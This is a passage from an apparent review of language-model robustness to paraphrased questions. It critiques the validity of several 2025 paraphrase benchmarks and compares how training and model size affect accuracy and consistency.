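The evidence on newer models is less direct. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* tests people and language models on short problems about everyday cause and effect, in which changing one word changes the right answer. Both often failed to adjust their answers, and the models made much the same mistakes as each other. This is overstability, which word-scrambled pairs were built to expose, but it could have causes other than counting shared words. People also failed in ways similar to the models. The 2019 researchers had not found this with HANS.

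The large paraphrase tests of 2025, by Lunardi and colleagues, Navarro Carranza, and Choi, can't detect overstability because they all kept the correct answer the same.

### Paraphrases that nobody has read

Invalid rewrites remain as serious a problem as they were for synonym attacks. Wu and colleagues sampled 247 back-translated examples on which RoBERTa had changed from a right answer to a wrong one, and checked whether people could still answer the question. Only 53, or 21%, were suitable as tests. In most of the rest, a faulty paraphrase could have caused the wrong answer.

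GPT-3.5 chose the suitable examples for the final set of 158 questions, because checking every example by hand was too slow. Of the examples it marked as suitable, 69% were, so as many as 49 of the 158 questions may be unfair. DeBERTa gave 141 exact answers with the original passages and 65 with the paraphrases, a net loss of 76. Even if all 49 doubtful questions were among those losses, about 27 would remain. The weakness is therefore real, but the published drop could be nearly three times the true one.

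Lunardi and colleagues did not have anyone read their paraphrases, but plan to in later work. They argue that the paraphrases are good because models give more distinct answers as the number of wordings grows. But adding a wording, good or bad, can never reduce the number of distinct answers. Bad paraphrases would produce the same pattern, and probably a stronger one.

Even a low rate of bad paraphrases would matter. If 5% of them changed the meaning, 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of the questions would have at least one bad paraphrase among their five. Not all of these bad paraphrases would change a model's answer, but the possible effect is as large as the 15–30% that Lunardi and colleagues measured. They found that the first and fifth paraphrases gave the same average accuracy, but this doesn't rule out bad paraphrases, since both sets could contain the same share of errors.

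Navarro Carranza read some paraphrases and found that the model had sometimes added or left out information despite instructions to keep every detail. Some of these errors remained despite automatic checks and repeated attempts.

Choi gave the paraphrasing models the answer options and the correct answer along with each question. This should help them preserve the meaning, though it could also let a hint slip into the new wording. A question qualifies for RoParQ when a "perfectly correct" wording turns into a failure after paraphrasing, and a paraphrase that makes the question unanswerable will often cause this. Bad paraphrases are therefore likely to be more common after selection than before it.

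### Training on paraphrases

Training on reworded inputs still helps most on other reworded inputs. When Hudson and Al Moubayed trained MQAN with the 70 training wordings of each question, its total score on the 30 test wordings rose from 245.0 to 370.9, almost its score on the original questions. T5 started higher and gained less, rising from 388.7 to 403.2, and its total on the original questions fell from 430.8 to 412.4.

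They also tried to teach the models about paraphrasing in general by adding a task, either recognising paraphrases or writing them. MQAN learned to recognise paraphrases well, with an F1 of 85.7, but its total on the reworded questions fell to 172.1. Evidently a model can recognise that two questions mean the same and still respond to them differently. Learning to write paraphrases raised the total to 268.4, but the gain came entirely from sentiment, where the score rose by 49 points, while the other six tasks together lost 26. Neither task helped T5.

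Wu and colleagues expanded their models' training data with about 8,000 SQuAD questions whose passages had been paraphrased through Finnish. On the hard test set, which also used four other languages, four of the five models regained between 1.6 and 5.7 of the roughly 40 F1 points they had lost to the paraphrases. The smallest model, DistilBERT, lost another three. Some of the added training examples were probably invalid too, since nobody had filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning.

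Choi trained three small language models to check that their answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased. Each training example contains a question and a paraphrase. The model has to restate the question in its own words, write another paraphrase, and confirm that it would choose the same option for the new paraphrase.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy, before → after | Average spread in points, before → after |
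|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

On general knowledge, all three models became more accurate and more consistent. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but got more questions wrong, while Mistral got more right but became slightly less consistent. Choi acknowledges Llama's drop in accuracy and presents the training as effective overall. The training and test questions came from the same two paraphrasing models and passed the same filter, so the gains could be smaller on paraphrases written by people.

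### Size and newer models

Larger and newer models are generally more consistent. Among the models Lunardi and colleagues tested with more than about 15 billion parameters, accuracy and consistency rose together, with a correlation of 0.79. Among the smaller models, more consistent models tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. The smaller group includes all six models that seem to choose the same option every time, which would make them perfectly consistent but wrong about three-quarters of the time. This may explain the negative correlation, which Lunardi and colleagues find puzzling.

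Choi's untrained models include three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen3.

| Model | General knowledge, accuracy | General knowledge, spread | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 22.0 | 73.8% | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.9% | 10.7 | 86.3% | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 88.2% | 10.4 | 93.4% | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% | 13.9 | 94.2% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 86.6% | 11.4 | 93.5% | 6.1 |
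| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 9.3 | 95.9% | 2.8 |

The spread was half as large for the second-smallest Llama as for the smallest, but that comparison is unfair to the smallest model because Choi had picked the questions on which it was inconsistent. Going from 70 to 405 billion parameters, a fairer comparison, reduced the spread by about a third in mathematics and hardly at all in general knowledge. The smaller Qwen model was more consistent than the larger one in mathematics, which suggests that training matters as well as size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most consistent model on both sets, but it had written a third of the wordings, and those may have been easier for it.

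On general knowledge, training reduced the smallest Llama's spread from 22.0 points to 16.2, about halfway to the 70-billion-parameter version's 10.7. Choi describes the trained small models as often close to much larger ones, but these figures don't fully support that.

In Humanity's First Exam, family pass⁴ ranged from 18.6% for the weakest of the 18 models to 92.4% for the strongest, although even the weaker models could nearly always solve a family at least once. The newest models have closed most of the gap on simple tasks, but two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, scored only 73.7% and 80.5%, according to Faisal.

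Using more computing power to let a model reason for longer before it answers has had mixed results so far, depending on the task. Lunardi and colleagues had models write out five lines of reasoning per question and take a majority vote. Only some of the models could follow this procedure reliably. Accuracy usually rose by less than 3%, and consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%. Most of the models tested predate training for long reasoning. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning made newer models more reliable on text and symbols, but helped far less when the model had misread a picture.
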